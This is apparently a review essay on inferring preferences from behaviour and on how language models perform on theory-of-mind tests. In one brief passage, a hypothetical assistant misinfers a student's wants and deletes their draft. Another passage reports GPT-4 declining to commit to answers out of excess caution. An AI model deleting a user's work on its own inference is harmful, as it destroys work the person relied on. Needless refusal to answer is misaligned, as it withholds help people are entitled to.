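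An experimenter who could rearrange the agent's world in any way she liked could recover its whole reward function to any precision. First she would have it choose between pairs of places until she found the ones it valued most and least. Then she would have it choose between each remaining place and a gamble between the best and the worst. If it is indifferent between a place and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best, that place is worth 70% of the way from worst to best. Real experimenters have much less control. Amin and Singh simulated agents on a 10 × 10 grid where they could change only the walls. The best estimates from a single maze were typically wrong by more than 5 for at least one square, although the most valuable square was worth only 10.

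Observers may not need to know the whole reward function. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a proof that if an observer watches behaviour in environments that differ enough, what she learns about rewards will carry over to new environments, even if she has not fully identified the rewards.

Two ambiguities remain whatever experiments we run. The first concerns only units, since an agent behaves the same whether we count its rewards in dollars or cents. The second is that the agent may value everything equally, in which case any behaviour would suit it. Amin and Singh reasonably set this possibility aside, since they assume that the agent chooses perfectly and that we are watching it because it seems to want something. Without the assumption of perfect choice, the possibility is harder to dismiss.

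### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann call whatever turns someone's wants into actions a planner. It includes all her skill, biases and mistakes. If *R* is her reward function, *p* is her planner and *π* is her policy, meaning what she would do in every possible situation, then

*p*(*R*) = *π*

The observer sees *π* and has to work out both *p* and *R*. This is like having to name two numbers when told only that they multiply to 12.

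Suppose the woman in the shop example buys lunch at the far shop whenever it is open and at the near shop when it is closed. If we ignore the effort of walking, at least three explanations fit her choices.

| Explanation | Value of far shop, near shop, no lunch | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | 2, 1, 0 | Takes the most valuable option available |
| Anti-rational | −2, −1, 0 | Takes the least valuable option available |
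| Fixed habit | 0, 0, 0 | Goes to the far shop if it is open, otherwise to the near one |

In the second row, she would rather go without lunch than eat at either shop, but she reliably does the opposite of what she wants. In the third row, she wants nothing. All three rows predict the same lunches every day.

The theorem generalises this. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The one-line proof is to choose the planner that ignores the reward function and always produces that policy. Her behaviour therefore doesn't rule out any reward function.

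This matters to anyone who wants to help her. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues about a helper's loss, meaning how much worse he does than the best possible helper would. If he has no idea which reward function is hers, then whatever he does, his loss under at least one candidate is at least half the worst possible loss.

### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

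When several theories fit their data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. That preference seems like it should rule out the theory that the woman is anti-rational. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this idea with a standard measure of simplicity, Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given thing.

If the shortest program for the woman's policy is 10,000 characters long, a planner and reward function that explain her behaviour can't together be much shorter than that, because running the planner on the reward function produces the policy. If the pair took only 4,000 characters, adding a short instruction to run them would give a program for the policy well below the 10,000-character minimum, which is a contradiction.

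The fixed-habit explanation comes very close to this minimum because its program contains only the policy, a reward of zero and an instruction to ignore the reward. Another contrived explanation, equally short, gives her a reward of 1 for doing whatever the policy prescribes and 0 for anything else, and a planner that takes the highest immediate reward. The anti-rational explanation needs only two more minus signs than the rational one, so the two are almost equally simple, however long their programs are.

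Armstrong and Mindermann also think the true explanation is longer than the contrived ones, because it has to describe people's biases in detail. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A true account of the planner would have to include the size of each such effect. Their claim about length is a conjecture that they argue for but don't prove. If it is right, a preference for simplicity favours the wrong explanation. Their main conclusion doesn't depend on it, because even if the true explanation were as short as possible, the fixed-habit explanation would be about as short.

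One technical objection is that a program's length depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true explanation is a single character, but they would have to know that explanation first. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not help. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the explanation that a person only follows a fixed habit, but not one in which the person follows a habit in half of all situations and pursues a made-up reward in the rest.

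### Why watching longer does not help

Observing the agent in new mazes helped Amin and Singh because they already knew how it made choices. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows the person's complete policy, meaning what the person would do in every maze, so she would learn nothing new from more observations.

The same is true of interventions that change only the person's situation. Telling the woman that the near shop is open can distinguish a false belief from a preference, but only if we assume that she picks the option she thinks is better. Each explanation has an anti-rational version, in which her wants are reversed and she picks the option she thinks is worse, that predicts the same response.

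Assuming that people are roughly rational is enough to rule out the implausible explanation that the woman hates lunch and always defeats her own aims. Less extreme cases are harder. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Most people would say that the student underestimated the work. An observer who thought the student's weakness was for short-term pleasures might conclude instead that the student enjoys writing late at night. A computer assistant that concluded this might delete the draft so that the student could have the pleasure of writing it again. Both explanations make the student roughly rational, so assuming rough rationality doesn't show which one is right.

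### A known bias can still hide a preference

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) examines a case in which the observer knows exactly how someone departs from rationality. The departure is in how the person discounts delayed rewards. Most work on inverse reinforcement learning assumes exponential discounting, in which a reward loses the same fraction of its value with each step of delay. Only this kind of discounting never makes people change their minds merely because time has passed. Experiments suggest that hyperbolic discounting describes people better. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward *t* steps away counts for 1/(1 + *kt*) of its value, where *k* measures impatience, so value falls steeply at first and more slowly later.

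Their example is a gym membership. Buying it is worth −1, exercising −16, and enjoying the benefits afterwards 30. Going home is worth 0. With *k* equal to 1, the whole plan looks worthwhile in advance:

−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

Once she has bought the membership, exercise is no longer a step away, and the rest of the plan looks worse than going home:

−16 + 30/2 = −1

What she does depends on how well she knows herself. A "resolute" person sticks to her original plan and exercises. A "naïve" person buys the membership, expecting to use it, and then goes home. A "sophisticated" person foresees this and never buys it.

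An observer who sees someone buy the membership and go home cannot tell whether she wants to be fit, even if he knows that she is naïve and exactly how impatient she is. A second woman, who gets 1 from buying a membership, −1 from exercising and nothing from being fit, would behave in the same way, because to both women buying looks worth 1 in advance and exercising looks worth −1 when the time comes. Even if both chose probabilistically, using the softmax rule, they would make each choice with the same probability. Yet a friend who wanted to help them overcome their impatience should encourage only the first to exercise.

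Skalse and Abate proved that this problem is general. In nearly every environment, even unlimited data are consistent with reward functions that would call for different actions from someone who weighed a one-step delay differently. The theorem concerns one environment at a time, and in this case watching people in other environments can help. If a pill made people fit without exercise, the first woman would want it and the second would not care. But this works only because the observer knows how both women make choices.

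In practice, an observer never knows exactly how a person's preferences produce their behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a complete account of this would answer many of the main questions of psychology. Every usable model is therefore misspecified, meaning partly wrong, so it matters whether a slightly wrong model leads to slightly wrong inferred preferences or very wrong ones. They cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of human choice led to large errors, though the errors shrank as the models improved.

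### A known goal can still leave the next action uncertain

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) reverse the question in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. They ask whether an observer who knows what an agent is trying to achieve, and that it chooses rationally, can predict what it will do in a situation she has never seen it face. They assume that the agent acts on a causal model of the world. Other work suggests that an agent must have such a model if it can cope with enough different environments.

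One example is an AI system that chooses between two treatments, A and B, so that as many patients as possible recover. It has learned exactly how often each treatment works. Each patient's blood pressure is at one of two levels, and hidden factors such as fitness affect both blood pressure and recovery. The hospital now wants to use the system for patients who take a second drug, which always puts their blood pressure at the first level.

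Only 40% of the original patients had blood pressure at that level. All of these patients would recover with treatment B, and half would recover with treatment A. The data do not show how the other 60% would have done if a drug had changed their blood pressure, so the system could believe various things about them. Bellot and colleagues built two causal models that fit all the data equally well.

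| Causal model | Expected recovery with A | Expected recovery with B | Treatment the system would choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 80% | B |
| Second | 80% | 40% | A |

An observer who had seen every past decision and its result could not say which treatment the system would choose.

Past behaviour still narrows the possibilities. In this example, it limits B's expected advantage to between −40 and +80 percentage points, compared with −100 to +100 without it. Bellot and colleagues derive the exact condition under which an observer can rule out a decision. This is easier if the new situation was common in the past, or if the observer has seen how the agent behaves when someone sets some of the same variables from outside. If the agent learns that something has changed but not how, the observer cannot rule out any decision.

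These limits apply to the best case, in which the observer can see the agent's goal. If the agent is actually pursuing a different goal, she also has to assume something about how closely its real goal is related to the one she sees. Without that assumption, she again can't infer anything from its past behaviour about what it will choose in the new situation.

### Building in the biases, or learning them

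The most direct reply to Armstrong and Mindermann is to build likely biases into the model. In one example from Evans and colleagues, a walker takes the shortest route towards a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. A nearer branch of the shop was open, so her route makes little sense if she wanted doughnuts from the start. A model that allows for hyperbolic discounting infers that either she chooses very erratically or she was heading for the café and gave in to temptation. In the second case, she must value the café more than the doughnuts, but not by enough to resist them.

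People reason similarly. In one group, 120 participants knew that the walker was familiar with the area and had watched her go to the café twice before. They rated temptation as the best explanation. Participants with neither piece of information more often suggested that she did not know about the nearer branch or liked the second one better.

In a harder case, the walker chose doughnuts on two trips and, on another, took a long detour around the doughnut shop to reach the café. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café, and 54% of 50 participants agreed. A model that did not account for temptation concluded that she preferred doughnuts. Since 54% is close to an even split, the match between the first model and the participants mainly shows that both found the evidence unclear.

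This approach resolves the ambiguity only by assuming which biases people have and how common each one is. Someone who smokes every day may enjoy it or may wish she could stop, and the model's answer depends partly on the probability it gave each possibility beforehand. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates language models' preferences together with the flaws in how they choose, but it also starts from prior probabilities for both. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out another common assumption, that a person's way of choosing stays fixed, though people often behave differently once they learn more about their options.

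Shah and colleagues tried to learn the biases from data instead. They simulated twelve kinds of agent moving around small grids. Some planned perfectly, some were impatient or short-sighted, and some misjudged risks. Half also made random slips. A neural network learned to imitate how each kind of agent planned, and the researchers then used it to infer what the agent valued. To judge the result, they calculated how much of the available reward a perfect planner would collect by pursuing the inferred values.

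The researchers knew that data alone could not be enough, so they added assumptions. All versions of their method assumed that an agent plans the same way in similar grids. One version was also given the true rewards in 7,000 of its 8,000 examples, and it reached 89.5% on average. Another was given no rewards but started from a network trained to plan almost perfectly, and it reached about 86%. Learning the biases helped, since networks that learned nothing about bias and assumed either random slips or perfect planning reached 79.7% and 67.0%.

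Neural networks, however, are imprecise planners. For all six kinds of agent that made no random slips, an exact planning program that ignored their biases did better than the networks that had learned those biases. The same program reached only 8.7% for an agent whose sole flaw was making random slips. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for now, machines would need some built-in knowledge of human biases. Better networks might change this, but they would still need assumptions, as the results for the perfectly rational agent show.

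| Method | Share of available reward | Actions predicted in new grids |
|---|---|---|
| Network that started near rational | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Network with no such start | 2.6% | 72.4% |
| Exact program that assumed near-rationality | 98.1% | 25.7% |

The network that best predicted the agent's actions recovered almost nothing about what the agent wanted. It had split the behaviour into a planner and a reward function that together matched the actions well, though both were wrong. The exact program scored low on prediction partly because several actions were often equally good, and it had no way to tell which one the agent would pick.

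### Words, feelings and what people share

To work out what someone wants, an observer also needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call a "normative assumption", a belief about what people are likely to want, or what counts as roughly rational, that cannot be learned from behaviour alone. One example is the assumption that people who say they regret something really do. If the walker comes out of the doughnut shop and says she wishes she had gone to the café, this assumption supports temptation as the explanation over a love of doughnuts. The online essay *Normative assumptions* suggests extending the idea from regret to other things people say.

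Speech is valuable evidence, but the theorem still applies to it because talking is also behaviour. The anti-rational walker would say the opposite of what she felt. A walker's words help only if we assume that people usually tell the truth about themselves, and we know that they sometimes don't. Emotional expressions are harder to fake, but we still have to assume that a smile usually means a person got what she wanted. These assumptions are much safer than perfect rationality, and we can check them against one another. If the walker says she regrets the doughnut, looks unhappy and takes a detour the next day, it would be odd for all three signs to mislead us in the same direction.

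People work out what others want every day, and often agree. Since the theorem applies to them too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that they must share assumptions they did not learn by observing behaviour. Engineers could build the same assumptions into a machine, or it could learn them from people's judgements, but it would then make people's mistakes too. People also don't share all of these assumptions. In one study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about which choices between gambles were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

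We have better reason to trust some of these assumptions because people have similar bodies and brains. Each of us knows at first hand that hunger makes us want food rather than want to avoid it. We still have to assume that other people are the same, but biology supports that assumption independently of how they behave. Like simulation, this reasoning works less well for tastes and values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) questions whether a single reward function can represent human values, partly because people may construct their preferences as they go along.

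### Looking inside

None of these replies resolves the ambiguity using behaviour alone. The theorem shows that simplicity cannot choose between two mathematical descriptions, but a person is a physical object. A reader of Armstrong's work therefore suggested that simplicity might still favour a physical person who competently pursues good outcomes over one who incompetently pursues bad ones. Armstrong (2019), in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, replied that a person's preferences are an interpretation we choose to adopt, not a fact about the person.

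This resembles Dennett's intentional stance, but *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* distinguishes the two by their purpose. Dennett wants to predict behaviour, and the anti-rational explanation does this as well as the rational one, although he excludes it by treating the agent as rational from the start. Armstrong wants to know what people prefer so that a machine can help them get it, and for that purpose the choice between the two explanations is crucial.

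Davidson, by contrast, holds that which desire caused an action is a fact about the person, even if her behaviour does not reveal it. An example from Armstrong and Mindermann's own paper supports him. Alice is playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards could beat her hand, but Bob is playing as confidently as if he held them. Alice stays in. She may want the money and think Bob is unlikely to have those cards. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and infer from his confidence that he does have them.

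If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code to see whether it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and stays in if that chance is above 50%, or estimates it from Bob's manner and stays in if it is below 50%. Watching her play a hand in which she could see Bob's cards would also help, but only if we assumed that she does not act against her own aims.

Reading the code requires an assumption too, since a variable called "chance of winning" might stand for something else. But this assumption is easier to test, because a researcher can change the cards or Bob's manner and see whether the variable changes. She would have to find the variable in a human brain before she could run the same test there.

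## How well do language models do on these tests?

Researchers usually test language models for theory of mind with written stories like those about Maxi, Sally and the crayon box. In 2023 the best model solved about as many of these as a six-year-old does. Recent models get almost all the standard stories right but still fail some altered versions. Researchers disagree about whether the tests measure the same thing in a machine as in a child.

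### The early dispute

Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford University, started the dispute. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2023), he gave eleven models 40 new false-belief tasks. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate." She has never seen the bag before and cannot see inside it, but she is delighted to have found it. The model has to complete one sentence about what she believes is in the bag and another about what she loves eating.

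A model could get this story right just by repeating the label. So Kosinski added three control stories in which the person is not mistaken, for example because the bag is open or someone has told her what is in it. He also wrote all four stories again with popcorn and chocolate swapped. A model solved a task only if it answered all 16 questions about these eight stories correctly. A model that guessed between the two foods each time would succeed about once in 65,000 tries.

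In the version of Kosinski's paper published in 2024, the oldest models solved no tasks. Two OpenAI models from November 2022 and March 2023 solved 20%, and GPT-4 solved 75%, matching six-year-olds. Kosinski preferred the explanation that the models had theory of mind. The alternative, he thought, was that the tests did not measure it, and psychologists would have to reconsider what they had concluded about children.

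*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) changed Kosinski's stories so that the person was no longer mistaken, and gave them to GPT-3.5, the best model in Kosinski's first round of tests. Ullman altered another of the stories too, in which John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box. The table shows the probability GPT-3.5 gave to the wrong answer.

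| Change to the story | Wrong answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 98% |
| A friend she trusts has told her it holds popcorn | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | John thinks the cat is where he left it | 94% |
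| The cat is on the containers, not in them | John thinks the cat is where he left it | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | John thinks the cat is where he left it | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Mark thinks the cat is where John left it | 99% |

When the bag was transparent, GPT-3.5 correctly favoured popcorn as the food Sam loves, but typing two spaces instead of one before a sentence changed its answer to chocolate. Ullman argued that failures like these should outweigh many successes, as they would for a program that had only memorised its times tables.

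Natalie Shapira and colleagues then tested such changes systematically. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each answered only 18.8% of the questions about transparent containers correctly.

*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2 with people on five kinds of test. The people and all three models did almost perfectly on ordinary false-belief stories. GPT-4 did better than people at recognising irony, understanding hints, and explaining why characters said things that were not literally true.

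GPT-4 did worse than people at recognising a faux pas. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains, and her friend Lisa calls them horrible. When the researchers asked whether Lisa knew that the curtains were new, GPT-4 tended to reply that the story didn't give that information. When they asked instead whether Lisa more likely knew or didn't know, GPT-4 got every question of this kind right, so its earlier errors came from too much caution about committing to an answer. Llama 2 did better than people on the original questions, but the correct answer to those was always that the speaker did not know. Follow-up tests suggested that Llama 2 tended to give that answer whatever the story.

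Later in 2024, Melanie Sclar and colleagues introduced ExploreToM, a program that searches for plausible stories that language models get wrong. GPT-4o's accuracy on these stories was as low as 9%. Because the program selects difficult stories, this figure doesn't measure how often GPT-4o would fail on ordinary ones. But it means that standard tests, on which GPT-4o scored well, had missed many of its weaknesses.

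In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang and colleagues (2025) replied to Kosinski that the newer models' sudden improvement probably came from special training on such tasks. Models might also have learned the pattern from ordinary text, or from the people who rated their answers during training, who all have a theory of mind. Pang and colleagues had no direct evidence of special training, but they suggested a way to look for it. A model trained on false-belief stories should attribute false beliefs to characters who have none, for instance when a container is transparent.

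### Newer models and altered stories

The models in those early studies are no longer among the best. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested the reasoning models GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 mini. Apart from one mistake by Grok, these models answered every question about Sally and Anne correctly, including questions about what one character thinks another believes.

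In case the models had already seen Ullman's altered stories, the researchers wrote new ones based on the same changes. The models mostly did well on the stories with the transparent bag, the friend's advice, and labels the person could not read or had written herself. But none fully solved two versions of the cat story that replaced the cat with a flower, one with transparent containers and the other with the flower on top of the containers. GPT-5 got half marks on the first, and every other score on these two was zero.

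In its reasoning about the second version, Claude wrote that Adu had put the flower on a chest and left before Lin moved it onto a suitcase. It then called the story "a classic false belief task" and wrongly concluded that Adu would look on the chest. Pang and colleagues had predicted this kind of mistake. De Haan and colleagues think the real difficulty is that the model can't picture the room, where a flower on top of a suitcase would be in plain view. Both explanations may be right, because a model that can't picture the scene has less information to rule out the familiar answer. Neither explains well why the same models passed the test with the transparent bag.

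Extended reasoning helped Claude on the altered stories, where it scored 10 points out of 14 with reasoning on and 7 with it off. In one of these stories, Jake fills a shoe box with toys and labels it "nike shoes" himself. Claude without reasoning answered that Jake would believe the label, then corrected itself when the researchers asked why. De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more reliable at finding answers they could already reach. However, they used very few stories and gave partial credit when a model corrected itself.

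*Understanding Artificial Theory of Mind* (Nickel, Schrewe and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models from 2023 and 2024 on ten kinds of change. The results are out of date as a measure of what the best models can do, but they are still useful for comparing the changes. The table gives the models' average accuracy on some of them.

| Story | Answering directly | Reasoning step by step |
|---|---|---|
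| No change | 67.2% | 89.6% |
| Irrelevant details added | 66.7% | 78.6% |
| A known trickster gives misleading information | 36.1% | 61.1% |
| Transparent container | 38.9% | 43.5% |
| "On" instead of "in" | 32.9% | 24.2% |
| Belief depends on someone's feelings | 37.6% | 25.5% |

In a story of the last kind, Esther's parents give her a closed gift box with a card saying they are sure she will like the present. She has told them that chocolate truffles are the only sweets she likes, so she will expect truffles, although the box contains licorice. Reasoning step by step made the models worse at such stories. Nickel and colleagues did not test people on the same questions. Each model's score for a single kind of change also seems to be based on at most 14 questions, so small differences between scores mean little.

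### Keeping track of a conversation

FANToM, a test that Hyunwoo Kim and other researchers published in 2023, uses conversations instead of hidden objects. Someone leaves a group, misses part of the discussion and comes back. The model then answers questions about what she now believes, who knows a particular fact, and who could answer a question about the part she missed. Under the strictest scoring, a model gets credit for a conversation only if it answers all the questions correctly. GPT-4 had the best model score in 2023, 12.3 out of 100, while graduate students scored 87.5.

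In a 2026 rerun with 174 of the original 870 question sets, GPT-5.5 scored 67.4, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60. Some of the improvement may come from the grading, because the rerun used a language model to judge the answers, while the original used simpler methods that could misread them. Developers have since released stronger models, so the remaining gap may now be smaller.

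The models were better at choosing between two statements about what someone believed than at listing everyone who knew a particular fact. People did about equally well on both, as one would expect if they answered every question from the same understanding of the conversation.

The models both overestimated and underestimated what people knew. In one conversation, Nathaniel joined after Josue had described volunteering in Ecuador, but Claude Opus 4.8 assumed that Nathaniel knew about it. In another, GPT-5.5 did not count a man as knowing something he had heard, apparently because he had not said anything to confirm it.

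### When the person is right

If models have learned to expect false beliefs, they should do badly when the person in a story has a true belief. Two studies tested this with the same 192 short passages. In each passage, one person puts an object in one place, and someone else moves it to another while the first person is either watching or away. The passage ends with an unfinished sentence about where the first person "thinks" the object is or where he goes to look for it. The researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to the two places.

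Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tested 41 open models, whose internal values anyone can download. Only 14 responded reliably to whether the person had seen the object being moved. The best models chose the right place 74.5% of the time, compared with 82.7% for people. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points with each tenfold increase in model size. The best closed models might well do better still, but Trott and colleagues left them out because developers do not reveal enough about how the models were trained.

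In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) found that, among 17 open models, larger ones were better at questions about false beliefs but worse at questions about true beliefs. The wording of the question also had a large effect. The table shows how often three sizes of one model, OLMo 2, chose the right place before any training to follow instructions. Size is the number of adjustable values in the network.

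| Size | False belief, "goes to get" | False belief, "thinks" | True belief, "goes to get" | True belief, "thinks" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 4% | 56% | 100% | 69% |
| 13 billion | 54% | 94% | 90% | 19% |
| 32 billion | 83% | 98% | 75% | 35% |

When the question used the word "thinks", the 13-billion-parameter version scored 94% on false beliefs, but it chose the wrong place about four times out of five when the person had watched the move. A researcher who tested only false beliefs with that wording could mistake the 94% for an excellent understanding of belief.

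Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that this comes from how people use the word. Someone who says "Alex thinks that Bo went to the store" usually isn't sure that Bo did, or knows that he didn't. A model can learn from such sentences to expect a mistake whenever "thinks" appears. The researchers also measured how the word changed one model's internal activity, and then added or subtracted that difference while the model read other stories. This mostly shifted its answers in the direction they expected.

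People have the same bias. Trott and colleagues found that the word "thinks" affected people's answers about as much as it affected the average model's. But people's answers depended more on whether the character had seen the move than the model's did.

Further training does not necessarily solve the problem. In Kouwenhoven and colleagues' sample, training models to follow instructions reduced the effect of the wording, but training them to reason increased it. Some closed reasoning models have also done badly with true beliefs. On a reworded set of Sally-and-Anne stories, OpenAI's o1-preview correctly answered every question about a false belief but only 36% of those about a true one. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, did worse on false beliefs, with 38.5% correct compared with 80.5% on true ones. De Haan and colleagues took these results from Kim and colleagues' 2025 study of thought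 tracing.

Children of four and five often fail true-belief tasks too, perhaps because the question seems so easy that they suspect a trick. A model might also have learned that people rarely ask where someone thinks an object is unless it is a trick question. Whatever the cause, a high score on false-belief tasks alone is poor evidence that a model is keeping track of what the person saw.

### Are the altered stories fair?

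Strachan and colleagues gave 757 adults the kinds of altered story that Ullman used, and the adults also failed half of them. We don't conclude from this that the adults have no theory of mind, so the same failures can't by themselves show that a model has none. Strachan and colleagues suggest that people and models may have stuck to the familiar script or not thought about what transparency means.

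Ullman's changes test knowledge of objects as well as minds, and models trained only on text may lack some of that knowledge. Pi and colleagues tried to find out where models go wrong by adding one piece of information at a time to the story about the transparent container. GPT-4 answered about 20% of the questions correctly at first. Replacing "transparent" with "see-through", or adding that anyone could see inside, made no difference. Adding that the character looked at the container raised the score to 40%, and adding that she also recognised what was inside raised it to 90%. Adding that she recognised what was written on the label raised it only to 27%, so the extra length alone does not explain most of the improvement.

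Pi and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 had failed to infer that a person who looks into a transparent container will recognise what is inside. This problem is more specific than having no idea of belief, but it isn't only a problem with objects, because theory of mind includes working out what someone knows from what she can see. Infants in Meltzoff and Brooks's blindfold experiments had already begun to reason about what others can see. The successful hint nearly gave away the answer, since anyone who recognises popcorn will believe that it is popcorn.

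Mistakes in the tests can also make models look worse than they are. In one FANToM conversation, Collin talks about his family's New Year's Eve tradition while Elena is there. Elena leaves. Later Nina arrives and says she is back, and Collin greets her as Elena. According to the answer key, Collin believes Nina doesn't know about the tradition. A model answered that he believes she does, since he seems to have mistaken her for Elena. That answer is at least as reasonable as the one in the key.

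BigToM, a set of short stories written by a language model, also contained errors. GPT-4o scored 82.4% on it in the AutoToM study but 98.0% after Kim and colleagues corrected it. The two groups may also have asked the questions differently, but a gap this large is a reason to check the answer key before concluding that a model misunderstood a story.

### Does a pass mean the same for a machine?

Memory of the published stories probably explains only part of the models' success. Strachan and colleagues wrote new versions of their tests, and GPT-4 did about as well on these as on the originals. Kouwenhoven and colleagues searched OLMo 2's training data and found none of the passages they used. The model could still have learned the general form of a false-belief story, which is so common in psychology that it is easy to recognize even with new names and objects.

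Ullman gave some examples of changes that confuse a model but declined to list every kind, because developers could then train the next model on examples of each, and it would pass without anyone knowing what it had learned. ExploreToM shows that this kind of training can work well. A model trained on its stories scored 27 percentage points higher on an older false-belief test than it had before.

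Learning from examples doesn't rule out theory of mind, however. The older signers in Nicaragua also passed a false-belief test only after years of contact with people who talked more about minds. It matters more whether the learning carries over to different situations. Pang and colleagues therefore recommend testing models on stories with radically different patterns, not just new details. They also propose training an older model on the tasks. If its score rose sharply without a change to its design, patterns in the training data could explain the newer models' success.

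Like Block, Ullman thinks the process behind an answer matters as well as the answer. A model that passed all his altered stories might therefore still lack theory of mind. He compares its answers to a recorded "have a nice day", which we can ignore without being rude. Psychologists could still trust the same tests for children, who learn from far less language and probably think differently from a model.

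He gives a good reason to ask for more evidence from a machine, but if taken too far, his argument would mean that nothing a machine did could count in its favour. Pang and colleagues take a more practical approach, comparing language models to animals, whose theory of mind researchers assess by ruling out simpler explanations one at a time and looking for different kinds of evidence that agree. De Haan and colleagues set a lower standard, under which a system has a skill if it acts as though it does. Even by that standard, the models they tested had a gap in their theory of mind, because they couldn't tell that Adu would see the flower.

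*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey from October, still describes the models' success as brittle when the format of a test changes. It adds that models do not always act on their correct predictions of what someone will do. Models can also outperform people in interactive tests. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5 matched people in one strategy game and beat them in another.

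### Few questions about motives

Most of these questions are about what someone believes or knows. The passages that Trott and Kouwenhoven used, like the story about Maxi, make it obvious what the person wants. FANToM's questions are about who knows what. Nickel and colleagues acknowledge that they left out reasoning about desires. Kosinski did ask what food Sam loves, but the story says she is delighted with the bag, so the answer follows from what she believes is in it.

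Strachan and colleagues' tests include more questions about motives, such as why someone told a lie or made a joke, and GPT-4 answered these better than people did. The newer models in de Haan and colleagues' study made only occasional mistakes on similar stories. In one story, a father walks into a flour-covered kitchen and says how clean it is. Claude and Grok considered sarcasm as an explanation, but answered that he had not yet seen the mess.

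Models did much worse when they had to infer a goal from someone's movements. The table gives more of Kim and colleagues' results on the household searches in MMToM-QA, where guessing would score about 50%.

| Model | Questions about beliefs | Questions about goals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74.5% | 39.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 73.5% | 24.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 97.1% | 44.9% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 51.0% |
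| o1, medium effort | 94.1% | 60.2% |

The difference between the two columns is large, especially for the three OpenAI reasoning models, which answered almost every question about beliefs correctly. Newer models may do better.

This may be because the stories about lies and jokes involve familiar motives, such as sparing someone's feelings, which writers often describe. In the household test, the model has to use where someone goes and what she passes by to work out what she wants. Kim and colleagues also replaced the names of objects and places with letters, because some of the original combinations defied common sense. The models therefore could not guess the goal from what people usually look for in a kitchen.

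## Do language models treat mental states as causes of action?

A language model might correctly say what someone believes, and correctly say what she will do, without using one answer to reach the other. If it has a causal model of behaviour, its answers should fit together. Muchovej and colleagues designed a test of this in which the answers don't have to match people's. They argue that theory of mind, if it really is a theory, should have three properties:

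- **Coherence:** it combines beliefs, desires and costs systematically to predict actions.
- **Abstractness:** it makes the same predictions when only the surface details of a situation change.
- **Consistency:** it uses the same model to predict actions and to explain them, so the mental state it infers from an action is one that would lead to that action.

A theory could have all three and still be wrong about people. For example, a system might predict that people will pick the fruit they dislike. It would fail ordinary tests, but it would be consistent if it also inferred that anyone who picks an apple dislikes apples.

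### Fruit and films

In the container task, a man stands in the corner of a large room and wants a piece of fruit. A closed box is within arm's reach, and a covered basket is about fifty steps away. Each holds apples, oranges or both. Muchovej and colleagues told GPT-4o what the containers hold, what the man believes they hold and which fruits he likes, and asked it to predict which container he would go to. They tested all 243 combinations of nine possible contents, nine beliefs and three desires (he never dislikes both fruits).

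The film task has the same structure, except that the drawback is waiting instead of walking. A man at a foreign film festival speaks little of the local language. He can see a film that starts in 5 minutes or one that starts in 90, and each is an action film, a romance or a mixture. Films last two hours, so he can't see both.

Muchovej and colleagues compared GPT-4o's predictions with those of a simple program that weighs beliefs, desires and costs, and with versions of the program that had parts removed. The table shows how often GPT-4o agreed with four of them.

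| What the program considers | Fruit | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs, desires and costs | 87% | 60% |
| Desires and costs | 66% | 49% |
| Costs only | 74% | 45% |
| Beliefs and desires | 28% | 25% |

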